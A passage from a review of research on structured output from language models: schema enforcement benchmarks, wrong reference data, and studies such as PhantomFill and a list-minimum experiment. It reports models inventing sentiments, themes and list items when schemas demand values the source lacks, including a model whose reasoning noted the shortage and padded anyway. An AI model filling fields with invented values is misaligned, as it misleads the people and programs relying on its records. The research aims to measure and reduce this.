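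LLMStructBench has the most detailed figures on how enforcement affects errors. Tenckhoff and colleagues had GPT-4o invent records and write an email from each one, and checked the results by hand. The resulting 995 emails cover support tickets, sick leave, equipment loans and similar matters, and each contains every fact that its schema asks for. Tenckhoff and colleagues tested 22 models with five prompting methods. The table gives the totals across models for three of these methods.

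| Method | Fully correct records | Wrong values or extra fields | Missing values or fields | Failed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema in the prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Schema enforced | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Both | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

Adding enforcement to the prompt almost eliminated failed outputs, but the number of fully correct records fell slightly and the number of mistakes rose by nearly half. Some of that rise is an artefact of counting, because wrong values are counted only in outputs that parse. But that can't be the whole explanation. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had only one failed output without enforcement, and its fully correct records still dropped from 433 to 364 when enforcement was added.

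The fall in missing values may not be an improvement either, because a program can detect a missing delivery date and look it up but can't easily detect a wrong one. Enforcing the schema without describing it in the prompt gave the worst results of the three, with more than twice as many mistakes as prompting alone.

The best models here, GPT-4o and Gemma3 (27B), got 52% of records fully correct, even though they scored 0.96 out of 1 on individual fields. Both models are old now, and any difference in a string counts as a mistake, so these scores are less useful than the comparison between methods.

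With long documents, the main obstacle is producing a valid record at all. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 35 PDFs, including credit agreements, CVs and company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Only 4.6% of fields passed, which is the paper's best-known result, but invalid outputs count as zero. Singh and colleagues cite the figure without explaining this. No model produced a valid record for any of the SEC filings, whose schema has 369 fields, and those filings account for 84% of all the fields scored. Without them, the pass rate is 28.0%.

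Ferguson and colleagues also report that 72.9% of fields passed among valid outputs, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. The 107 valid outputs had 1,874 schema fields in total, and 844 fields passed, which is 45%. The researchers may have left out fields they couldn't score separately, such as those inside lists. Even the 28.0% includes failures unrelated to reading comprehension, because Anthropic's service rejected every credit agreement for exceeding its 100-page limit.

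When Ferguson and colleagues repeated the experiment with structured-output modes, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, mainly because all three providers rejected the schema for CVs. Where the providers accepted a schema, the effect on accuracy varied. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. GPT-5.2's pass rate on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, probably because it had often returned an empty response without structured-output mode.

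### When the reference answer is wrong

All of these scores depend on the reference answers being right. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) reports a substantial amount of wrong or inconsistent reference data in every public benchmark it reviews. One reference answer lists an examination date as a date of birth, and another lists a course number as a ZIP code. In a collection of leases, one contract gives its end date as December 2014 and the attached registration certificate gives December 2013, but the reference answer accepts only the 2014 date.

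Goh and Mueller don't estimate how common such errors are. Wrong references mostly lower the scores of accurate models, since a model that reads the text correctly loses a point whenever the reference is wrong. They also make high scores harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their text records still contained an error after review, so a perfect model might score slightly below 100% on their benchmark.

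Goh and Mueller corrected two existing datasets and wrote two new ones to get more reliable numbers. The table shows the percentage of fields and of whole documents that two models got right.

| Task | GPT-5: fields | GPT-5: documents | Gemini 3 Pro: fields | Gemini 3 Pro: documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news and filings | 94.9 | 70.0 | 93.5 | 62.4 |
| Personal information | 97.9 | 46.0 | 97.9 | 44.0 |
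| Insurance claims | 76.7 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 30.0 |
| Data tables | 95.6 | 76.0 | 96.4 | 77.0 |

Field accuracy is much higher here than on the Structured Output Benchmark, but a large share of documents still contain at least one error. Field accuracy can also overstate a model's performance on the personal-information task, because most of the schema's 56 fields are empty for any given message. In a sample message about a course fee, only four fields have a value, so a program that always answered null would get 93% of the fields right. The insurance scores can understate performance, because each claim has only four top-level fields, each containing several values, and one wrong value seems to make the whole field count as wrong.

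Cleanlab employees ran these tests and use the datasets to promote the company's method for detecting errors, so they benefit from showing that errors are common. Still, the tests cover reasoning models and use corrected references, which makes them a useful complement to the larger benchmarks.

### Models from late 2026

Newer models do better, but they still make errors in many documents. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), a separate benchmark despite its similar name, reports the share of documents that a system extracts perfectly. The share was 61% for Claude Opus 5.5, 59% for GPT-6 Astra, and 56% for LlamaExtract, a commercial extraction service. Both models ran as coding agents that could write scripts to process a document. Runs that failed or exceeded a limit count as zero, so the remaining 39% for Claude may include documents for which it returned nothing. As in the older tests, a system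 could score well on individual values and still get few documents entirely right.

Giving a model more steps doesn't always help. *CroissantMiner* (2026) tests how well systems fill in a standard description of a machine-learning dataset. With GPT-5.4, a single pass scored higher than every agent design, by 0.034 to 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 0.70 in a single pass, and GPT-5.4 about 0.67. These are composite scores, so they don't directly measure the share of values that are correct.

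### Redesigning the schema and checking the output

When a model fills in a schema badly, developers can change the schema, add checks, or do both. *PARSE* (Shrimal, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Amazon, tests each option separately. One component rewrites the schema over several rounds. It adds descriptions and rules, flattens nested parts, and generates code to convert the results back to the original format. A second component checks each record for missing fields, values that don't appear in the source, and broken rules. If a check fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again.

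Shrimal and colleagues measured accuracy against reference answers, and their baseline already used constrained decoding. These are the percentages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Data | Baseline | New schema only | Checks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 24.5 | 31.4 | 89.2 | 93.1 |
| Amazon's retail conversations | 75.0 | 77.1 | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Task-oriented dialogues | 92.3 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 94.8 |

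The checks helped much more than the new schema on every dataset. But the jump from 24.5% to 89.2% on web pages probably overstates how many false values they removed. In the paper's example, the page describes a "2010 Subaru Legacy 2.5 i 4dr Sedan", and the reference answer is "2010 Subaru Legacy". The baseline copied the longer name and was marked wrong, although the two names differ only in detail and the longer one would have passed a check against the source. The paper doesn't report which of the three checks produced the gain.

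The retail conversations are more relevant to agents. In one, a user asks for sales data without giving a period, and the assistant asks which period, offering "last week, MTD" (month to date) as examples. The baseline filled in "MTD", treating the assistant's example as the user's answer. With the checks, the system returned nothing. In another, a user says they might change a price to either 39.99 or 49.99 dollars. The baseline chose 49.99, while the version with checks returned nothing. An agent acting on the baseline's record would have changed the price before the user had decided on one.

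On web pages, the checks raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average time per extraction from 9 seconds to about 26. With the redesigned schema, which needed fewer retries, the average was 19 seconds.

### Changing the model, the prompt or the schema

A developer can also change the results unintentionally. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema choices*, examined this with 1,500 hospital discharge summaries. The schema has 17 fields for facts such as whether the patient had a kidney injury, each with the value "yes", "no" or "not documented", and one field for the main reason for admission, with 47 possible values. Murin wrote three prompts for this schema and ran each on all the summaries with both GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano.

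The study has no human reference answers, so it measures agreement and can't show which output was correct. All the records Murin compared were valid.

Given the same prompt, the two models chose different main reasons for admission in 46% to 48% of the summaries. Changing the prompt had less effect, altering the larger model's answer in about one summary in eight. The smaller model gave different answers to two prompts in 26% to 32% of cases in a larger sample.

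If each summary has exactly one right answer, at least one of two models must be wrong whenever they disagree, so a disagreement rate of 46% implies an average error rate of at least 23%. But some of the 47 categories overlap. A patient with a faulty heart valve could reasonably go under "cardiac valve disease" or "other cardiac". Where a field has no single true answer, disagreement reflects the schema more than the models' accuracy. The larger model used catch-all categories like "other cardiac" for 26% of its labels, compared with 44% for the smaller model.

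For the 17 yes/no fields, Murin measured agreement between prompts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The median was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", the medians rose to 0.81 and 0.91, and 68.6% of all disagreements disappeared. Direct contradictions, where one prompt led to "yes" and another to "no", made up only 1.9%.

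The models mostly agreed about whether a summary reported a condition. When it didn't, they were inconsistent about whether the doctor had ruled the condition out or the summary didn't mention it. This is a problem for anyone who relies on escape values. Merging the two values makes the outputs more consistent by discarding a distinction that an agent may need in order to know when to ask.

### Letting software copy what it already knows

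The surest way to prevent a model from miscopying a value is to avoid having the model copy it. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turns the logs of an industrial shift into structured summaries. In the first version, a model received the whole log and wrote the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section.

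The developers checked whether each field's correct value already existed in the input. It did for more than half of the fields, including timestamps, record numbers and severity levels. In the new version, software copies those fields first. The model then answers only specific questions about each log entry, such as which section it belongs in and how to classify it. When the software merges the copied fields with the model's answers, it always uses the log's values for the copied fields. If the model has returned a different value for one of them, the software discards that value and records the conflict. Finally, the model links the summary's conclusions to log entries.

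On 15 synthetic logs, the share of summaries with all required content rose from 0% to 47%. The remaining failures came from shifts where the operator had logged no system conditions, which left some sections empty. After the developers made the software write an entry saying it had found nothing, the share rose to 73% and then to 100%.

That 100% measures completeness. The tests also checked the copied fields for correctness, and every one matched its source. But Microsoft didn't measure how often the model's classifications were right, and it describes the links to log entries as the least validated part of the system.

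Other reports from software teams also mix these measures. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) compares six ways of connecting the same model to a schema in Python. Across all six, 68.4% of outputs were valid, and the average quality score, assigned by a program, was 0.638 out of 1. Three of the libraries produced valid records almost every time and the other setups did much worse, so a low validity rate can come from the surrounding code as well as from the model. Many of the valid records still failed automated checks of their contents.

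The refund agent could divide the work as Microsoft's system does. If the customer files the ticket from an order page, software can copy the order number and take the delivery date from the shop's records, so the model can't get either one wrong. The model would still have to judge the customer's sentiment and whether they are asking for a refund.

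## Do required fields make models invent values?

In most of the accuracy tests above, the source text contains the answers, but agents often must fill in a record from a text that lacks one of the facts, like the blender ticket with no delivery date. A model may state in a sentence that a fact is missing and still enter a value when given a field for that fact.

### One question in three formats

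Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this by keeping the input and the question the same and changing only the format of the answer. The main inputs were forty social-media posts, each with counts of likes and replies (12,400 and 870 in one case) but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people reacted. Nobody can tell what 870 replies say from their number, so Usman counts any concrete description as a fabrication. Thirteen models answered in each of three formats:

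- two to four sentences of prose;
- a JSON record in which every field has an escape value, either "insufficient_evidence" or null;
- a JSON record with required fields and no escape values, including an enum for sentiment and a list with a minimum length.

The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a fabrication. Code scored the JSON answers by looking for concrete values, and a language model judged the prose answers. Each percentage comes from 40 trials, except that Claude Opus 4.8 had 53 for each JSON format.

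| Model | Prose | Record with escape values | Record without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B (each) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused every time) |
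| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (refused 39 of 53) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

GPT-5.5's fabrication rate changed the most. It fabricated once in 40 prose answers and never when the required field had an escape value. When the field had no escape value, it fabricated every time. For example, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

The 100% fabrication rate is partly a result of the test's design. The third format requires every record to name a sentiment, and the scorer counts a fabrication if a record names even one. Anyone required to submit the same form, however careful, would also score 100%. The figure shows that GPT-5.5 always followed the schema, and that the schema caused much of the fabrication.

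### Enums and text fields

Usman's second set of inputs separates the fields. It consists of 20 support tickets with details such as priority and number of earlier contacts, but the customer's message reads "call audio not transcribed". GPT-5.5 had to fill in three required fields without escape values:

| Field | Type | Tickets with an invented value |
|---|---|---|
| customer_sentiment | enum | 20 of 20 |
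| main_complaints | list of text with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| representative_quote | text | 0 of 20 |

The model was given a high priority and three earlier contacts and entered "frustrated", but it wrote "no quote available" in the quotation field. Usman concludes from this pattern that models fabricate most in fields that have no room for a disclaimer. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard".

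The conclusion is plausible but rests on one model and 20 tickets. In the test with social-media posts, the same model invented themes in a list of text entries, even though it could have written a disclaimer there. A disclaimer also helps only if somebody reads it. A dashboard that displays representative_quote would show "no quote available" as the customer's own words.

### How much does the format explain?

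Since the input and question stay the same, Usman attributes any difference between the columns to the format. This is hard to dispute for GPT-5.5. The format can explain little for most of the other models, because they were already fabricating values in prose. Eight of the nine open models fabricated values in at least 82% of their prose answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 98%.

Across the thirteen models, the fabrication rate is on average about 10 percentage points higher with the record without escape values than with prose. Without GPT-5.5, the average rise is only 2.5 points, so the paper's general claim that the form itself causes hallucination depends heavily on one model. Some other models also changed a lot. Gemma 4 e4B went from 65% to 100% and Mistral 7B from 82% to 100%, while Haiku fell from 55% to 0% because it refused to fill in the record.

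The scoring method also differs between formats, since a language model judged only the prose. A second judge agreed with the first in 93% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. At that kappa, the judges would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance, so 93% is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-5.5's 2% rate would almost certainly still be low if judging errors were corrected, but such errors matter more for middling results such as Haiku's 55%.

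Usman worked alone, generated the inputs from templates, and tested only English. The GPT and Claude models ran through coding tools (Codex and Claude Code), which may add instructions that Usman couldn't see. Usman argues that these would only weaken the effect, but they could just as easily strengthen it by telling the model to follow formats strictly. Nobody appears to have repeated the three-format comparison on the frontier models released since then, so GPT-5.5's reversal remains a single result.

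### Refusing by breaking the schema

Given the record without escape values, Haiku wrote a paragraph in all 40 trials explaining why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. Opus did much the same in 39 of 53 trials. On the support tickets, Haiku and Sonnet refused all 20 times. Opus returned valid JSON, but in its own structure, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason.

Sonnet described the mood of an unseen crowd 90% of the time but never invented the words of an unheard customer. Usman suggests that safety training may treat putting words in a person's mouth as worse than summarising a crowd. The ticket schema also asks for a quotation, which makes the fabrication more obvious. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, a model's record on one kind of field is a poor guide to its behaviour on another. When Usman supplied the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and all three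 Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals weren't general caution.

A program that expects a record crashes if the model returns a paragraph of honest explanation instead. Usman calls this the "refusal tax". It's usually acceptable, because the program at least detects that something is wrong. Constrained decoding would prevent the model from giving an explanation in place of a record. Usman tried it only on open models, so this study doesn't show what Haiku or Opus would do if they had to produce a valid record.

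### Telling the model not to guess

Developers often try to prevent fabrication with an instruction. Usman tested one that told the model not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. When models answered in prose, the instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%, although these figures come from an earlier wording of the task. When they filled in the record with no escape values, four of the six models fabricated as often with the instruction as without it, including GPT-5.5 at 100%. Opus mostly avoided fabricating in both cases. Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by entering null in every field.

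Each model had only 10 trials with the instruction, so even a score of 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. The test is also odd because no model can obey both the instruction and the schema. Phi-4 followed the instruction and broke the schema, and GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Usman's results don't include the instruction combined with an escape value, which a sensible developer would use.

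Instructions may work much better when the model has an acceptable way to comply. In *PEN-STACK*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked three model families, without tools, for 240 quantities that only specialised software can compute, such as the number of unintended sites a gene-writing enzyme would hit. With a plain prompt, the models stated invented figures for 97% to 100% of the quantities. With an instruction against fabrication, two invented none and the third, a small local model, invented 5. In this test, a model could comply by not stating a figure as fact. The task and models differ from Usman's, so the comparison is only suggestive.

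### Do models use an escape value when they have one?

In the test with social-media posts, GPT-5.5 chose an escape value in every trial and Opus in 91%. Haiku chose one in 42%, Gemma 4 26B in 40% and Sonnet in 10%. The other eight open models did so in at most 8%. Gemma 4 26B fabricated in 88% of its prose answers but only 60% of its records with escape values, so Usman's claim that all nine open models ignored the option is too strong.

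Usman then repeated the test on five of the open models, using constrained decoding with a grammar that always permitted the escape values. All five models still fabricated in every trial. On the three fields that determined the score (sentiment, main themes and a representative reaction), none of them used an escape value in 40 trials. On a fourth field, for how controversial the post was, Qwen2.5 7B used it nine times and Llama 3.1 8B three times.

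Usman reads this pattern as evidence that the models knew about the escape and chose not to use it where it would have meant giving no answer. This can be true of only two of the five models, because the others never used the escape. Alternatively, the models may have misjudged the evidence. A typical output called the sentiment "positive", and 12,400 likes do suggest approval, though they are weak evidence about controversy. But the same output also quoted a reply that didn't exist, and the likes gave no basis for that.

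*EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with newer open models. It has 3,182 questions about products from Chinese shopping livestreams. The model sees images, video and text, and returns a JSON record that includes an answer and a yes/no field for abstaining. In 668 cases, the researchers removed the evidence or made it contradictory, so the model should abstain. The table gives results for some of the models, in percent.

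| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6 | 20.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.6 | 21.4 |
| TLive-Omni-9B | 55.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 22.6 | 27.2 |

The closed models again did better than the open ones. The six closed models abstained in 75% to 97% of the cases that called for it, compared with 16% to 56% for the four open models. Qwen3-Omni-30B abstained slightly more often when the question had an answer than when it didn't, so its abstention field was useless. Even GPT-5.5 declined about 407 answerable questions along with 648 unanswerable ones, so 39% of its abstentions were unnecessary. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because they drafted the reference answers, 94% of which human reviewers accepted unchanged.

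Open models can abstain often if the prompt makes the option prominent. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), open models abstained on 20% of questions when the prompt stated a scoring rule with a confidence threshold. Adding a line to the answer format that named the abstention reply raised this to 91%. The line also restricted the format, but such a restriction alone lowered abstention, so naming the reply probably caused the increase. The models weren't comparing their confidence with the threshold, though, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one point.

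A high abstention rate alone does not show that an escape value works. On the tool-call abstention benchmark in *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a model that always abstained would score 100% on one half of the test and 0% on the other.

Models are also less likely to reject wrong options when those options are plausible. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose from lists where the only correct choice was "none of the above". They picked it in 93% to 100% of lists when the other entries were random, but in only 7% to 37% when the other entries were plausible wrong choices from European Court of Human Rights cases. A sentiment field is closer to the legal lists, because "negative" is never an absurd label for a complaint. When the legal lists omitted "none of the above", the models' average confidence in their wrong choices was still at least 0.83, so low confidence wouldn't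 have alerted anyone to the errors.

### Lists with a minimum length

A schema can also require too much by setting a minimum length for a list. If an email contains one request and the schema requires three, the model can't satisfy the schema truthfully. It can still fill the list with real text copied from the email, which it can't do for a missing sentiment.

Barali and Paudel tested this with 558 documents from nine annotated collections, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and novels. Each document contains between zero and six true items of the kind requested. Eight open models had to list all of these items and return at least $k$ items, with $k$ set to 1, 3 or 5. The researchers registered their plan, including five main comparisons, before the full run.

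In one example, the email contains one request, for a colleague to estimate how much time they will spend on a project, but the schema requires three. Qwen3.5-9B returned that request, the next sentence of the email (which is not a request), and "Thanks, Alan".

The table covers documents with fewer than $k$ true items, for $k$ = 3 and 5. A minimum is "shown" if it appears only in the schema in the prompt, and "enforced" if constrained decoding also applies it.

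| Condition | Lists longer than the true count (%) | True items missing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5 | 17.0 |
| Maximum shown | 35.7 | 20.9 |
| Minimum shown | 55.4 | 18.2 |
| Minimum shown, with a line saying fewer is fine | 31.0 | 24.3 |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1 | 8.6 |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0 | 13.6 |

The first row matters because models list too many items even when nobody sets a minimum. Showing a minimum raises that error rate by about 21 percentage points. Barali and Paudel also looked separately at cases in which a model's list had the right length when no count was shown. When they showed a minimum, 35% of those lists became too long, compared with 5% when they showed a maximum.

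The controls make the causal claim stronger than Usman's. Setting a maximum barely changed the share of over-long lists, so the effect doesn't come from simply having a number in the schema. When the document held enough items, setting a minimum made lists slightly shorter, so the effect doesn't come from encouraging thoroughness either. It appears when the minimum exceeds the number of true items in the document.

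When a document contains only one request, the instruction "List all the requests" conflicts with a schema that requires at least three entries. Barali and Paudel counted the short list as correct because the instruction is about the document in front of the model, whereas somebody wrote the schema before seeing any document. Someone who gives the schema priority would count the extra entries as compliance with the schema, but the measured change in length would be the same.

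All but the two smallest of the eight models clearly lengthened their lists. The smallest often failed to write a readable list, which lowers the averages. Larger and newer open models on hosted services, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, did no better. Across all nine hosted runs, the share of over-long lists rose from 35% to 66%. The study includes no closed models, but GPT-5.5 invented 3 lists in 20 tickets, which is weak evidence that closed models might pad less.

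Most of the padding was real text from the document, so many of the extra entries would pass a source check.

Few real schemas require a list to have two or more items, but 7.7% of those that Barali and Paudel counted require at least one item in a list of text or objects. This requirement can cause errors only when the document contains nothing to list. On such documents, models entered at least one item 35% of the time when there was no minimum, 42% when they were shown a minimum of one, and 82% when that minimum was enforced. The figure fell to 30% when "N/A" was allowed.

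### Remedies that help only partly

The simplest remedy was a line in the prompt: "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." It reduced the share of over-long lists to 31%, slightly below the rate with no count, but models then missed 24% of true items, up from 17%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 still wrote longer lists with this line than with no count.

Allowing "N/A" under an enforced minimum cut the share of over-long lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models hardly used the option, and more than 80% of their lists were still too long. Ministral 3 14B used it so readily that only 24% of its lists were too long, half its rate with no count, but it missed 29% of true items, compared with 7% before. Gemma 4 31B was more balanced, with 30% of its lists too long and 7% of true items missing.

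Retrying made the problem much worse. When a list was shorter than the minimum, Barali and Paudel sent it back to the model once with the validation error, as many software libraries do. Most of these lists had no more items than the document supported, so the retry mostly put good answers at risk.

| Model | Too long before the retry (%) | Too long after the retry (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0 | 69.0 |
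| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0 | 78.3 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.5 | 81.6 |

The error message repeats the demand for more items, so it's unsurprising that the models complied. A developer who watched only the validation rate would count the retry as a success. Barali and Paudel didn't test a retry message that also allows fewer items.

Letting the model reason first didn't help either. When Qwen3.5-9B was shown a minimum list length, its share of over-long lists rose from 43–47% without reasoning to 81–83% with it. In the reasoning for 88–89% of these over-long answers, a search for typical phrases found references to the shortage. The model apparently identified that the document contained too few items, then padded the list anyway.

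### Why would a model fill in a field it can't answer?

Usman's proposed explanation is that developers train models to follow a schema as a hard rule but to abstain only as a soft preference, so models follow the schema when the two conflict. Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning fits this explanation well. The prompt that Feng and colleagues used to test structured output is also consistent with it, since they told models to fill a missing required enum with the first value on the list and missing text with hash characters. In the refund agent's schema, "positive" comes first, so under this instruction a customer who expressed no feeling would be recorded as "positive". Software can easily detect a row of hash characters, but a filler "positive" looks the same as a real answer.

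Usman's main evidence is that three Claude models each behaved differently, and the differences didn't follow model size. This suggests that training matters. It doesn't show which part of training matters, because Usman had no access to the details of how Anthropic trained the models.

A different explanation is that ordinary accuracy scores reward guessing. Suppose a model gives probability $b$ to the field being blank in the source and probability $p$ to its best candidate being right. If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong value or an unnecessary null scores zero, null earns $b$ on average and the guess earns $p$, so guessing is better whenever $p > b$. With $p = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$, guessing scores higher on average even though the guess will be wrong 70% of the time. If each wrong value scored $-1$ instead, the guess would earn $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average and null would be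 better. Training on scores without such a penalty should encourage fabrication in prose as well. This fits most of the open models better than Usman's explanation does, but it doesn't fit GPT-5.5, which rarely fabricated in prose.

Shan and colleagues ran the closest thing to a training experiment. Fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni-30B on about 8,000 examples raised its rate of correct abstention from 23% to 83%. Further training that rewarded correct responses to two versions of the same question with different evidence raised it to 89%. Unnecessary abstention fell from 27% to 11%, so the model didn't simply learn to abstain more. Another common training method, applied after the same fine-tuning, lowered correct abstention from 83% to 72%. Models can learn to use an abstention field. But the training examples had the same format and kind of question as the test, so these results don't show that training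 on schema compliance caused the original failure.

A direct test would train several copies of one model on the same ordinary schemas, along with some schemas they couldn't fill in honestly. Each copy would learn one way to handle the second kind: fill them in anyway, use an escape value, or return an error. The researchers would then test all the copies on new subjects, in prose and in records. If Usman is right, the copy that learned to fill in everything should fabricate much more than the others in records but be about as honest in prose.

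An easier check, which needs no training, is to give a model an input with no replies. Researchers could ask it whether the input contains any replies and, in a separate conversation, have it fill in the record. If it answers "no" but still enters a sentiment, it has read the input correctly and the format is causing it to invent the value. If it answers "yes", it has misread the input, and a better schema won't help much.

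### What this means for schema design

The best-supported rule is to give every required enum an escape value if the source may lack the answer. The refund agent's sentiment field should have an entry such as "not_expressed". Usman says an automatic check for enums with no escape value would have caught every 100% result in the paper. But it would have missed the six open models that fabricated in every trial with escape values available. Developers using those models need to switch to a different one or check the output.

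The escape value also has to be valid under the schema. In one OpenAI example, an optional temperature unit has a type of text or null, but its list of allowed values contains only "F" and "C". Standard JSON Schema requires a value to satisfy both conditions, so a separate validator would reject null even if OpenAI's service accepts it. Adding null to the list avoids the problem.

The structured refusal that Opus invented is worth building into the schema. OpenAI allows alternatives inside a field but not at the top level of a schema, so the refund record could have a single field, "result", containing either the four usual fields or a status and a reason. The program would then receive a refusal it could read, even under constrained decoding. None of these studies tested whether models would use such an option more reliably than an escape value in each field.

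For lists, Barali and Paudel recommend setting no minimum length when the number of items depends on the document. If other software needs at least one entry, allowing "N/A" is a reasonable compromise, as long as the program doesn't treat "N/A" as an item. Retry code should distinguish between errors the model can always fix, such as a price written as text, and errors it may be unable to fix because of the source, such as too few items. When a list is too short, the program should accept it or pass it to a person.

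A developer should test the model with the schema it will use, on pairs of inputs with and without the relevant fact. For the refund agent, the developer could take 40 tickets that mention a delivery date and copy each one with the date removed. They could then count how often the model invents a date for the copies, and how often it enters null for the originals even though the date is there. Even if the model invented no dates for the 40 copies, the true rate could still be as high as 9%, so an agent that pays refunds automatically needs a larger test.

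## Can a check against the source text catch unsupported values?

A source check can catch an invented delivery date if every field in the record must hold both a value and a supporting passage copied from the input. *BatteryLake* (2026), a paper on collecting data about ageing batteries, defines this formally. For each field $f$, the model gives a value $v_f$ (or a symbol for abstaining), a verbatim passage $e_f$, the document $s_f$ that contains the passage, and a confidence score $c_f$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives a value, $e_f$ must occur in $s_f$ and must entail $v_f$, meaning that if the passage is right, the value must be too.

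Here are four entries that the refund agent might make for the delivery date:

| Value | Passage the model cites | Valid type? | Passage in the ticket? | Date in the passage? | Passage entails the value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | "It arrived on 10 March" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 10 March | "the jug was cracked when it came" | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2 March | "I ordered the blender on 2 March" | yes | yes | yes | no |
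| null | none | yes | – | – | – |

The type check accepts all four entries. A text search rejects both entries for 10 March, one because the ticket doesn't contain the passage and the other because the passage doesn't contain the date. It accepts the entry for 2 March, because rejecting it requires understanding the word "ordered".

A text search will reject some correct values. The right sentiment for this ticket is "mixed", a word the customer never used. The model can cite "Lovely packaging, shame about the contents", but comparing strings won't confirm that the quote expresses mixed feelings.

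### Asking for a quotation and searching for it

The simplest method is to ask the model for a quotation with each value and have ordinary code search the source text for that quotation. This works with any model, including those available only through a hosted service.

*FinVerify* (2026) checks the numbers used for financial agents' answers against the evidence. A model lists each number with a quotation from the evidence. Code then checks that the quotation appears in the evidence and contains the number. If either check fails, the code discards the quotation. The system abstains when it lacks evidence it needs.

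*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) tests a similar check on 224 facts from satellite test records. The code ignores differences in whitespace, compares numbers, units and certain keywords with the quotation, and replaces any value that fails with null. This turned the remaining plausible errors into missing values, but it also removed some correct values, and the prompt that asked for quotations caused new errors. Losing some values is acceptable in the refund program, because a null delivery date only triggers a lookup.

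A search can fail even when the model didn't invent anything. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that software searched for 5,427,588 quotations about plants and animals and found 90.12% of them word for word. Of the 536,231 misses, 37% came from a single field whose evidence was in a structured part of the source that the software didn't search.

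Formatting also causes false alarms. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested how models extract information from cyberattack reports and checked whether the reports contained the evidence the models gave. In a trial on 30 reports, the success rate was 4.6% when line breaks from the PDFs split sentences, and 22.0% after Qian fixed this. Most of the remaining failures occurred because models used a standard name, such as "Spearphishing Link", where the report described the technique in other words.

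Quotation matching suits numbers better than prose. *VERDICT* (2026), which extracts data about molecules from research articles, found 216 of 235 numeric values verbatim in the source articles. But only 325 of the 653 evidence snippets had strong support in the text, and 115 had no verbatim overlap with it.

### Decoding that can only copy

Another approach is to prevent the model from writing a false quotation. An ordinary schema grammar does not depend on the ticket's text, so the software has to build the constraint from the ticket.

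Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call their version constrained hybrid decoding. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket, which starts a quotation. If $S$ is what it has written since the bracket, $C$ is the set of source passages and $V$ is the model's vocabulary, the next token must come from

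$$F(S, C) = \{v \in V : S \text{ followed by } v \text{ occurs as a continuous span of some } c \in C\}$$

or be a closing bracket, which returns the model to free writing. Suppose the refund agent has written "[it" and, for simplicity, that each word is one token. The ticket contains "it came" and "it back", so the model can continue with "came" or "back" or close the quotation. It can't write "it arrived".

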